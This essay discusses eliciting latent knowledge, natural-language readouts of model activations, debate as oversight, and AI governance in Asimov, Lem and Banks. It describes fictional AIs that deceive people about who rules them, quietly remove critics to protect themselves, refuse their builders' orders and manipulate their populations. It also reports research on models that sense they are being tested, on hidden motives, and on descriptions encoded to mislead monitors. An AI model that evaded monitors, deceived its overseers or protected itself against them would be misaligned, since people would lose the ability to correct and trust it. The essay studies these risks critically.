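The owners could have a guard hide the diamond and put up a picture of it, then label the example "gone". Training on such examples would penalise a reporter that imitates someone who sees only the footage. But it might produce a reporter that imitates a person who knows all the guards' tricks, and that reporter would fail on a trick the guards had never thought of. Christiano and colleagues find much the same problem when people get better tools or help from other AI systems. Favouring the simpler reporter might not work either, because a translator has to convert between two pictures of the world that may be organised very differently, which could make it the more complicated one.

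In a housing office, statistics take the place of the camera. Suppose the waiting list falls from 3,000 families to 2,000, and officials conclude that 1,000 families have found homes. But according to the system's model, 600 of those families gave up and moved in with relatives. A translator would report this, while a simulator would repeat the officials' conclusion.

### When there are no human words for it

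The diamond is an easy case in one respect, because everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be in a vault. Christiano argued in a talk that solving only such "straightforward" cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. In such cases, according to the abstract in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it is fairly clear both what the model knows and how to put that into words for people.

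In the harder version of the problem, the system's concepts have no human counterpart. Suppose an official asks whether a family has settled into its new neighbourhood. The system has no feature for "settled" but tracks thousands of patterns in how the family lives. Some look as they would for a settled family, others do not, and officials have no words for the rest. A translator would have to decide what "settled" should mean here, which depends on what people care about as well as what the system knows. A good enough reporter would solve the case of the missing diamond, where the problem is opacity. Here the problem is incomprehensibility, and learning new concepts, as the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's, might reduce it only a little.

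People would have the same trouble when giving instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that human concepts don't describe well. Nobody can give an example of an option that people couldn't have imagined, so Conitzer writes short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with ant interests.

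In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, which are things ants might think to ask for. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when a disease wipes out the colonies. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants' nests. The ants could neither foresee this nor understand it afterwards.

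Stricter rules prevent the farms but also rule out much of the help. If the humans are allowed only to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. If they are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise, they lead sick ants away from the nest but cannot develop an antifungal, and the colonies collapse. A city that let its housing system do only what officials could understand would run a similar risk.

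In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would no longer be the same ants. If a city told an AI system to do whatever its residents would want if they were wiser, the system would have to make a similar judgment, and the residents could not tell whether it was wrong.

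The analogy may exaggerate how helpless people would be, since people, unlike ants, can ask questions and write things down, and have language, mathematics and schools. Conitzer considers whether people might keep learning, with help from AI, until they could understand everything important, and sees no reason to be confident of it. Conitzer's example is quantum physics, which people still have little intuitive grasp of after a century. But people can judge many of its uses without understanding it, as when a patient who has never heard of nuclear spin can tell whether a hospital scan found the tumour.

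Ants could have understood even the harm done by the anteater farms, since more ants get eaten than if the humans had left them alone. So people might understand a report of a decision's results even when they could not understand the reasons for it. This would help a great deal in housing, where many of the results that matter are familiar, such as cold rooms and long journeys to school. It would not help with the spaceships, because ants have no view on whether time should pass more slowly for them.

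Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers have less extreme systems in mind, such as ones that surpass people only in speed or certain skills. For those systems, the straightforward version of the problem may be most of what needs solving.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers have since built working reporters, and some of them avoid training on human answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a more direct route and trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal numbers. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden problems in a model. The training uses questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what a model's hidden instructions were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as a core limitation of such methods, and the vault's owners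 face the same one. Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in the numbers, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such cases.

The natural language autoencoder, described earlier, needs no correct answers, because training scores both of its models on how closely the second rebuilds the numbers from the first one's description. That removes the main reason for a reporter to copy human beliefs, but others may remain. Before the main training, the researchers teach the first model to imitate summaries that another AI wrote from the text alone, so it starts out describing what a reader of the text would notice.

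The method finds things that a model leaves unsaid. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, but the measured rate tended to fall when researchers made the tests look more realistic. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and asked an AI investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

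There is also some evidence that the descriptions capture what drives a model's behaviour. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the edited description back into numbers and used these to adjust the model. This changed the poem as intended about half the time, often making the line end in "mouse" or "house".

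However, the descriptions contain many false statements, which did not become rarer as training improved the score. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than details, so the researchers look for themes and try to confirm them by other means.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the score cannot guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Suppose the first model swaps the words "there" and "gone" in every description, and the second swaps them back before rebuilding the numbers. The rebuilt numbers and the score stay the same, but readers believe the opposite of the truth about the diamond. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such private codes in their models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating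 them into French lowered the score only slightly. But the proof means that someone has to test separately whether readers can rely on the words.

To do this, Denamganaï took about 95 real conversations with each of two open models and produced a short true account of each conversation. Changing one or two claims in it gave fluent false accounts. A judge, itself a language model, then had to pick out the true account using only the description of the model's internal numbers. Wording alone might give the true account away, so the same judge also tried with descriptions that belonged to other conversations. Its result with these mismatched descriptions is the floor in the formula:

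gain = (score − floor) ÷ (perfect score − floor)

For example, if the floor is 0.4 and a perfect score is 1, a judge that scores 0.7 has a gain of 50%. The actual gains were 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. When the judge could read the conversation itself, the gains were 92% to 100%. The descriptions showed which conversation they came from, but usually not whether a particular claim about it was true.

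The judge could have read the conversation instead, so a harder test used information found only in the model's internal numbers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. As in the vault example, the information was there, and a simple statistical detector could find the hint's influence in the internal numbers. But the reporter's descriptions never mentioned it. Both models were much smaller than the leading ones, so reporters for stronger systems may do better or worse.

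Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that translating models' internal activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Reading models' written reasoning may not make up for this, since Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

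### Weaker judges of stronger models

If nobody can fully trust a model's report, people could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. In the vault example, one system might tell the owners to shine a torch at the camera and see whether the diamond glints. The owners can carry out this test even though they could not have thought of it themselves.

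Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people as judges. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three short rounds. After the debate, the share of judges who chose the true answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be the false one, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser did not help.

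Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so debate moved these judges from below chance to only a little above it. Panels of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also report that people applied what they had learned to related questions, but that improvement was small enough to be luck. Results were mixed for weaker AI judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could have been chance.

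Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a likely reason for such mixed results. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one pairing, working alone, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge solved 12.5%.

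In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 over hearing the proposer alone, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit, so most of the improvement came from a single independent critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and unlike the test questions, a housing policy has no known correct answer to check against.

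A judge is also less likely to succeed the further it is behind the system it judges. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this across four games. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about 91% of the points. Elasky and colleagues note that oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that success fell in all four games as the gap grew. The gap between a superintelligence and any human judge might be much larger than 400 points.

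### What a summary must keep

A family that has been refused a flat needs only a summary of the system's reasoning, as long as it lets them object if something is wrong. Denamganaï's tests suggest judging the summary by whether the family can tell the true account of the decision from a similar false one that would lead them to act differently.

Suppose a letter tells the family that their "resources are too high". That could accurately describe the system's reasoning whether it had counted a second home they never owned or correctly added up their wages. In the first case they should appeal and bring the property records, but in the second an appeal would waste their time. The letter gives the general reason but leaves out the detail they need. Current tools for reading models have a similar weakness, because they are better at identifying themes than details.

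The summary would therefore have to include any fact about the family that affected the result and could be disputed. If the city put someone else's interests, such as a pensioner's, ahead of theirs, it should tell them, because they may want to object to that choice even if every fact is correct. It should also tell them what the system predicts will happen to them, especially where this differs from what official figures will show. For example, if the system predicts that the family will give up and move in with relatives, the city should tell them so, and not only that the waiting list is getting shorter.

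The city's letter could leave out the arithmetic and whatever counted equally for every applicant. It should leave out private details about other households, though the family may then be unable to check how it compared with them. Small considerations are harder to decide about. Suppose the family needs 100 points for a flat and has 96. A missed payment took off 3 points, and 2,000 minor considerations took off 0.01 points each, or 20 in total. The letter mentions only the missed payment. The family proves that the payment was the bank's mistake, goes up to 99 and is refused again.

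None of the 2,000 considerations would have changed the result by itself, so a rule that let the city omit any consideration that made no difference alone would let it omit all of them. A better rule would let the city omit considerations only if all the omitted ones together could not have changed the result. To write an honest letter, the city would then have to tell the family that 2,000 minor considerations lowered the family's score by 20 points and that no short account of them exists. The family could not dispute the considerations individually, but it could ask a councillor why the city uses such a total to decide who gets a home. If the considerations also changed one another's weight, the city might not be able to give a separate figure for them.

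A city could test its summaries without understanding the system. It could delete the record of the second home, run the system again and see whether the family now gets the flat, much as Denamganaï removed the hints. In some cases, this would establish the true reason. The city could then show residents several possible reasons and test whether those given the family's summary pick the right one more often than those given another family's. If the gain was only 12%, the summaries would be nearly useless for an appeal, however clear they seemed. The method does not work for predictions, because running the system again cannot show whether the family will end up on a relative's sofa.

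The city could also give each refused family a second AI system to look for faults in the letter. The debate experiments suggest that a single critique may be enough if the family or its lawyer can check it. They could use the property register to check a claim that the second home belongs to somebody with the same name. But they would have no way to check a claim that the city should have deducted 14 points for the minor considerations instead of 20, even though those 6 points would have got them the flat.

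## Asimov's Machines and Lem's Golem XIV

The city with 2,000 minor considerations wanted to write the family an honest letter, but a well-meaning ruler might instead decide that people are happier not knowing how it governs them. In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines run the world economy and don't reveal their reasons. Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV", part of which appeared in 1973 and the rest in 1981, describes nearly the opposite case, a military supercomputer that refuses to do its job and gives lectures instead.

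### Small errors in a perfect economy

Asimov's story takes place in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of the world, tell farms, mines and factories what to produce, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines count as robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. They cannot enforce their instructions, but people nearly always follow them because the results are so good.

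Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, the mercury mines at Almadén produce too little, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. None of this matters much by itself. But the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes, so Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, for help.

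Byerley has already asked the manufacturer's head of research to check the Machines, and learned that no human could. Mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain that could calculate. They used it to design a more complicated brain, used that one to design the next, and continued for ten steps. Byerley also gave a Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and the later results, and asked it to explain why the results differed from its answer. The Machine replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

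Someone may have fed the Machines false data, but an official tells Byerley that this hardly ever works, because a Machine rejects any figure that does not fit its other data. For example, it would refuse to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit. This check would catch one province that lied about its harvest, but perhaps not a country where every province lied in the same way.

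Byerley then finds that people involved in the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from Machines. Its members include five directors of World Steel, the canal's engineer, someone at the mercury company, and Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant has failed. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

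He found this pattern without understanding the Machines. If one manager in a hundred belonged to the Society (an invented figure), four managers picked at random would all be members about once in 100 million tries. A city could check its housing system in the same way. If waiting times grew only in the districts of councillors who wanted to scrap the system, a clerk with a spreadsheet could spot it, though working out the reason would be much harder.

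### How Calvin explains the errors

Calvin points out that the Society's members have all done badly. Byerley thinks that this is simply the price of ignoring good advice, but Calvin replies that nobody can really disobey a Machine, because it learns how each manager disobeys and allows for it. Suppose World Steel ought to make 100,000 tons, and its directors always make 5% less than they are told. (Calvin gives only the principle, so the numbers here are invented.) The Machine can ask for

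100,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 105,263 tons

The directors cut this by 5% and produce exactly 100,000 tons, believing that they have defied the Machine.

If disobedience cannot cause errors, and both the data and the Machines are sound, the errors must be deliberate. Calvin finds a motive in the First Law, which for Machines that serve humanity as a whole must mean that no Machine may harm humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore have to protect themselves, and they are quietly and gently removing the few people who threaten them. Vrasayana, for example, has lost his plant but has a job at the one that replaced it, with less pay and responsibility.

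After a cave-in at the canal, officials put the data of its engineer, Francisco Villafranca, through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca insisted that the Machine had originally given him the answer he used. The head of the region took this for an excuse from a member of a crackpot group, and Villafranca quit. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth but could not prove it. Nobody died, as far as the regional head remembers, but the cave-in could have killed people.

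### A worse Machine would do the same

Calvin's explanation fits the evidence, but so does a less comforting one. A Machine that cared only about staying in power would also get rid of people who wanted to shut it down. Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should change anyone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the Machine is kind ÷ chance of the evidence if it wants power)

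If either sort of Machine had an 80% chance of pushing out the Society's members, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1, and someone who thought the two sorts equally likely beforehand should still think so. The pattern is good evidence that the Machines protect themselves, but it doesn't show why they do.

The Machines' gentleness is some evidence that they are kind. If a kind Machine would always leave Vrasayana with a decent job and a power-seeking one would do so half the time, then finding him in a decent job raises the odds of kindness from even to two to one. But a clever Machine that wanted power would also have reason to be gentle, since a ruined man might attract more sympathy and more questions.

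Byerley could have run a more informative test by trying to outlaw the Society, but the story ends before anyone does. Calvin predicts that he would run into trouble at every turn. A Machine that only wanted to survive might welcome a ban on its enemies, while one that wanted to minimise harm would have a reason to obstruct it, because the ban would restrict civil liberties and the Machine already has a milder method. Obstruction would therefore be some evidence of kindness, though a cautious tyrant might also oppose a public purge.

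Calvin's confidence therefore comes almost entirely from the First Law, which Asimov gives readers as a fact about robots. Even if readers accept it, her argument also assumes that the Machines follow a broader version of the law, which she can't check. The ordinary First Law protects each human being, including Vrasayana, while the broader version lets a Machine harm a few people to spare many. The law also had to survive ten rounds of design, most of them by brains rather than people. If each round had a 99% chance of keeping it intact, the chance that all ten did would be about 90%. At 95% a round, it would be about 60%.

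Calvin's theory also makes it very hard to tell when the Machines are doing badly. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of output to nearly a tenth of one per cent. The official in charge puts this down to growth and complexity, but under her theory it could equally be part of a plan. She suggests that people might be better off in a farming society with a smaller population, or in a rigid caste system, and that if so, the Machines would be taking them there. Growing poorer would then be no evidence against the Machines. An official could likewise tell a refused family that the decision only looks like a mistake, and no track record would prove the official wrong.

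### Sparing people's pride

Calvin takes the Machine's reply about the steel to mean that it would not admit an explanation, not that none existed. She infers that people would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they knew that the Machines were directing humanity's future. Since unhappiness is a kind of harm, the First Law forbids the Machines to tell them. The head of research had suggested instead that the Machine could not answer because the data implied it might harm someone. A Machine with worse aims could have given the same reply.

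If Calvin is right, part of the problem is secrecy, because the Machines are hiding something simple. Their calculations may be incomprehensible, but she explains in a few minutes what they are doing, and Byerley understands it well enough to be horrified. People who accept that they cannot follow a system's calculations may stop asking about things it could easily tell them.

Byerley may be a robot himself. In an earlier story, "Evidence", an opponent accuses him of being one. He hits a man in public, which the First Law would forbid a robot to do, and wins the election for mayor. Calvin later hints that the man he hit was also a robot. She thinks a robot would make the best official, and that it would leave office after a decent term and never let people find out what had governed them, because the knowledge would hurt them. If her suspicion is correct, voters chose Byerley partly because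 of a trick. If the First Law counts hurt feelings as harm, it can excuse deceiving people about who governs them as well as how they are governed.

People in Asimov's world consent to the Machines in a sense, because they follow instructions that they believe are wise. But they think the Machines are advisers on production, and they have not agreed to be ruled by Machines that demote their opponents and might abolish cities. The head of the Tropic Region calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without if they had to. Refusing consent would achieve little, since the Machines have already allowed for disobedience.

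Calvin replies that humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always subject to economic forces, climate and war. Hayek's example of the price of tin supports part of this reply, but the Machines also ended people's careers for belonging to a society that opposed them, which the price of tin did not do. EBSCO's reference article on the robot stories describes robots that make human conflict avoidable while making themselves indispensable. The Machines' case for protecting themselves therefore grows stronger as people depend on them more, because removing them would do more harm.

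People can sometimes agree in advance to have information withheld from them. Patients in many drug trials agree not to be told until the trial ends whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A public might similarly let a government system withhold certain facts for a fixed period, with a court checking that it revealed them afterwards. Asimov's Machines keep their secret without such permission and with no end date.

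### The strategist that would not fight

Lem's "Golem XIV", which appears in English in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, takes the form of a book compiled by scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with forewords, instructions for visitors and the computer's lectures. The forewords describe how the United States spent decades building computers to plan its wars. The builders gave the computers values such as obedience to the president, and tried to make these as hard to throw off as a human instinct. A professor named Patch warned that a sufficiently capable computer could question any value, and that if it could not openly oppose an order, it might find a way round it. Officials mocked the warning, and later prototypes passed their tests.

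Golem XIV, whose full name includes the words "ethically stabilized", told the generals that it had no interest in their military doctrine or in American supremacy, and it did not change its mind when they threatened to dismantle it. Another machine declared that the best guarantee of peace was universal disarmament, and a general tried to attack it. The government had spent 276 billion dollars on machines that turned out to be philosophers. It eventually put Golem on permanent loan to MIT.

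Asimov rules out what Patch warns about, since his built-in law survives ten redesigns. Lem's built-in loyalties fail in a machine that has repeatedly rebuilt itself. Golem was also no more open than the Machines at this stage. It turned from a tool into its own designer without telling anyone, and later compared itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do. The writer of one foreword resents this. Irving Creve, the MIT scientist who wrote another, thinks the plan to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse. Both could be right, but the builders' tests and safeguards had nothing to do with how well things turned out. The builders were lucky that Golem wanted to think and had no interest in power.

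### Zones of silence

Golem places minds at different heights, with the human brain at zero and animals below it. It asks its audience to imagine enlarging a human brain like a balloon being inflated. At first the brain just becomes cleverer. Then it enters a "zone of silence", as a rising balloon enters a layer of cloud. It is now too large to work in the old way but cannot yet work in a new one. If someone redesigns it from outside, it comes out above the cloud with greater powers and can rise to the next layer.

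Evolution cannot cross such a zone because creatures must be able to survive at every step, and one with a paralysed mind would die. Golem thinks this is why human intelligence stopped where it did. Geniuses do not cross the zone either, since they come from rare combinations of ordinary genes. Golem remarks that it is better to be an ordinary human than a genius among chimpanzees.

If minds differed only by degrees, a superintelligence might be able to explain something to an ordinary person through a chain of helpers, each slightly less clever than the last. People might also keep learning until they caught up, a possibility Conitzer considered and doubted. If Golem is right that there are gaps between levels of intelligence, both plans fail. Education would improve people's understanding but never take them past the gap above them, and at least one helper in the chain would have to explain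 something across a gap.

Golem explains why evolution would get stuck at a gap but gives hardly any reason to think the gaps exist. Go professionals improved by studying AlphaGo's successors, which suggests that a large difference in ability need not stop people learning, though Go is a very narrow domain. Golem tells its listeners that it could not fit proofs into their language and so spoke "categorically", without supporting its claims. They have to trust Golem that the ladder exists, much as Byerley has to take Calvin's word about the Machines.

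### The fruits but not the knowledge

Golem can still tell people a good deal. It spends most of its first lecture arguing that evolution is a poor engineer and that living bodies are temporary scaffolding for passing on the genetic code. It explains this with parables and images, which it does not need for its own thinking. It compares the effort to giving birth to a leviathan, a sea monster, through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan is small enough, but then it looks like a flea. A full transcript of Golem's conversations would run to about 6,700 pages. Creve considers most of what it says unsuitable for the general public because it is too specialised or beyond anyone alive.

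Golem predicts that people will eventually want knowledge too large for their minds. A higher intelligence could then give them the benefits of this knowledge but not the knowledge itself, and they would become its permanent wards. They could instead rebuild themselves into beings that understood more, but then they would no longer be human. If they refused both, they would stagnate. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem agrees with much of what Golem says about the accidental origin of humans, but rejects Golem's view that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant.

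"Wards" seems too strong a word for everyone who benefits from something they cannot understand. A patient who takes a medicine without knowing how it works is not a ward. But a chemist may understand the medicine, and the patient's daughter could become a chemist. If an incomprehensible system housed a family, neither they nor their children could find someone who understood it or learn to understand it themselves.

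Golem says that it has no love for people and does not want any, but it claims to feel kindness towards them, which it shows by granting their wishes as long as this does no harm. It also tells them that they could destroy a machine mind like its own, which would not even defend itself. The Machines, by contrast, put their own survival first. People who can switch a system off still have some control over it, even if they understand nothing it says. However, Golem can model a visitor well enough to predict what they will think and say much later. It might not need to defend itself by force if it could persuade people not to switch it off.

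Golem also withholds some explanations it could give. It decides which guests may attend its sessions and which of them may speak, but refuses to give its criteria. The scientists first suspected a prejudice against scholars in the humanities, then gave up guessing. A rejected guest is in much the same position as a family that receives an unexplained refusal, but has less at stake because the guest only misses a lecture.

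### Honest Annie stops answering

Three companies also built the government a machine code-named Honest Annie, with "Annie" short for "annihilator", that was meant to surpass all the Golems. It received nine months of education, then cut itself off and stopped answering anyone. Officials suspected the builders of sabotage. Golem later tried several times to contact it, apparently with some success, but the two never communicated in words, and Annie remains a puzzle to Golem too. Golem thinks Annie was once like itself, saw a way to rise higher and took it without noticing there was no way back.

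People don't know what Annie's silence means. It could come from contempt, a fault, a plan they would hate, or thinking too absorbing to allow conversation. People can't interpret the Machine's reply to Byerley either, because a refusal to explain looks the same whether the hidden reason is kind or not. If a city's housing system went silent like Annie, officials would still have to allocate flats and might no longer know how to do it themselves.

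Golem eventually goes silent too. In one of its last lectures, it admits that it has thought about stopping mid-word. It argues that when two minds are far enough apart, the stronger can no longer tell the weaker anything essential and begins to prefer silence to simplifications that destroy the meaning. *To Hear the Other*, a critical essay on Lem, attributes some of the change to people, who gradually stop coming to the lecture halls and try to talk to Golem less often, while Golem realises that it cannot make inhuman words comprehensible. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, a summary on a website about Lem's work, calls Golem's departure "inexplicable".

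Golem only lectured, so people lost only its lectures when it left. If it had been running the economy, they could have starved. An AI that is free to refuse to fight a war could also stop running a hospital, so a government that depended on one would need a way to carry on without it. The Machines are more dependable in this respect because the First Law forbids them to abandon people.

### What an invented machine can prove

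Neither story is evidence about how a real system would behave, because the author decides what happens. Googe (2017), in a thesis on Asimov's robots, says Asimov still believed, even after the Second World War, that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict. The Machines' success reflects that belief. Lem, like any author, could not write down a thought beyond human understanding, so Golem's most important ideas never appear, and readers have only its assurance that they exist.

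Philosopher Mariusz Wojewoda (2025) argues that whether Lem's forecast is realistic matters less than the book's lasting questions about humanity's future and the role of intelligent machines. Stories can also test an argument. If someone claims that good results and gentle treatment prove a ruler is kind, one consistent story in which an unkind ruler produces both is enough to show that they don't. Asimov's story becomes such a story if we change only the Machines' motive, though no story can show how likely such a ruler is.

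### Kept safe or told the truth

The Machines look after 3.3 billion people and deceive them about who is in charge. Golem tells people things they do not want to hear and does very little for them. It has no interest in applied science, so if a city put it in its housing office, it might explain the subject very well but provide no flats.

Golem makes consent much easier, because people can listen, argue or leave, and many do leave. It is often rude, but it treats its listeners as adults who can bear bad news about themselves. The Machines protect people's pride by making sure they never learn that they have lost control of their future. Doctors once commonly hid a diagnosis of cancer to spare the patient distress. Most have stopped, partly because patients want to decide how to spend the time they have left. Byerley's citizens might likewise want to know that the Machines could be leading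 them towards a world without cities, even if they could do nothing about it.

Golem's honesty is a weak reason to prefer it to the Machines, because Golem gives up nothing by being honest. It never has to choose between the pensioner and the family with a newborn, and it never faces a famine that a lie could prevent. Someone who would have starved in an earlier century might accept the Machines' deception in return for food, but Asimov gives no sign that people would have gone hungry if the Machines had told them the truth. The famine had also ended years before the Machines began removing their critics.

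## Banks's Culture and care by greater minds

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined minds that look after people in almost every way, whereas Lem's Golem is honest but feeds nobody. They also mostly make no secret of being in charge, unlike Asimov's Machines, which deceive the people they feed. Banks's minds run the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy, which appears in ten books from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). When CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live there, he said yes and called it "my secular heaven". *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) quotes this answer before raising some doubts.

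### Passengers, pets and parasites

The most capable AIs in the Culture are called Minds. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks compares a Mind in its ship to a brain in a body. The ships do not need people to run them, and the people on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Each has a Hub at its centre, where an AI, often a Mind, runs the transport and factories and answers people's questions. Masaq', the Orbital in *Look to Windward* (2000), has tens of billions of inhabitants. Its Hub uses millions of human-looking bodies called avatars. Norman notes in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’* that the Hub could talk to every inhabitant individually while running everything else.

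Nobody has to work, and there is no money because there is enough of everything. People live about 350 to 400 years and can switch off pain. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull jobs, so that the Minds are not exploited either.

### Cable cars and slap-drones

Anyone in the Culture can call a vote on any issue at any time. Each citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected by a local issue may vote on it. A Hub usually carries out the result. People take turns as go-betweens but do not act as executives.

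Norman retells an example from *Look to Windward*. Bregan Latrey wants to build a cable car system across a wilderness on Masaq'. The Hub refuses to build it but gives Latrey the factory time to make the parts, and he finds volunteers. Opponents calling themselves the Preservationeers then start to undo the work. After many votes, including votes on who may vote, Latrey may finish as long as he does not build another elsewhere.

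The Hub helped with a project it disliked and let people settle the argument themselves, though little was at stake. Ships are less democratic. Banks says even the most arrogant of them "at least pretend to listen" when passengers ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, or find sarcastic articles about themselves on the network. Murderers can refuse the treatment they are offered, but they must accept a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for the rest of their lives to make sure they never kill again. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins*, considers the slap-drone a plausible extension of today's electronic ankle tags.

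On a favourable reading, the Culture has very little coercion. People have no reason to steal, drones take the place of prisons, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) describes the Culture as anarchistic, with intelligent machines handling most community affairs. Norman calls it close to a minimal state, but adds that the Minds do much of what a state does, so smoothly that people hardly notice. The Minds can also watch every part of their habitats. They could read people's thoughts too, but a strict taboo forbids it.

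### What the Minds do among themselves

Much of *Excession* (1996) consists of messages between Minds. In their spare time, the Minds invent universes with different physical laws and explore them, which they enjoy far more than anything in the physical world. People know about this pastime but cannot follow it, so they cannot understand a large part of the lives of the Minds that look after them.

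The Minds' feelings are easier to understand. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) finds that the Minds, like humans, are highly emotional. For example, a ship called the Sleeper Service once helped bring a couple together and feels partly responsible for how badly it ended. The woman has lived on board for forty years, pausing her pregnancy all that time. When the Culture needs the ship's help in an emergency, the ship demands in return that the man be brought to see her. Its motives are kind, but it is still arranging two people's lives to ease its own conscience.

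Other Minds in the novel secretly tempt the Affront, a cruel alien species, into a war it is bound to lose. Those who uncover the plot are mainly Minds too. Minds are also responsible for dealing with the Grey Area, the one ship that breaks the taboo on reading thoughts. They shun it and give it an insulting nickname, but do not stop it.

In *Look to Windward*, a Mind called the Hub cares for billions of people at once on Masaq'. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, had secretly tried to weaken the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians. The attempt caused a civil war that killed billions of them, and a Chelgrian agent comes to Masaq' to avenge them by destroying the Hub and killing billions of its people. The Hub foils the plan while the inhabitants enjoy a concert. The Hub is weary of its memories of an earlier war, in which it fought as a warship,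 and it dies together with the agent after choosing a successor.

The people of Masaq' nearly died because of a mistake most of them had no part in, and the Hub saved them before they knew they were in danger. This was excellent care, but it gave them no chance to learn from the danger or to demand that Contact change its methods.

### A population that suits its rulers

Jacobs asks why Minds that can run an Orbital so well failed to foresee the Chelgrian war. He suggests that their power may be "largely the power of control", and that they can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs but are much worse at predicting anyone else. The Minds invented that language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone notices that the champion player Gurgeh's personality changes when he mostly speaks a foreign language instead. If Jacobs is right,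 the Minds have a good record at home partly because they have influenced what their own people are like.

Some readers go further and argue that the Minds manipulate the whole population. Nearly everyone in the Culture has altered genes, and Banks told *Wired* in 1996 that people there had changed them to make themselves "relatively sane and rational". Nothing is compulsory, but by convention each person gives birth to one child, and most die at about 400 although they could live longer.

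The birth rate is the most puzzling of these. If a million people each gave birth to ten children, and their descendants did the same every century, the eighth generation would number 100 trillion, more than three times the population of the Culture. The Culture has lasted about nine thousand years and still grows slowly, so something must have prevented this. The Minds might be discouraging large families, or children who grow up in the Culture might come to want what most people there want.

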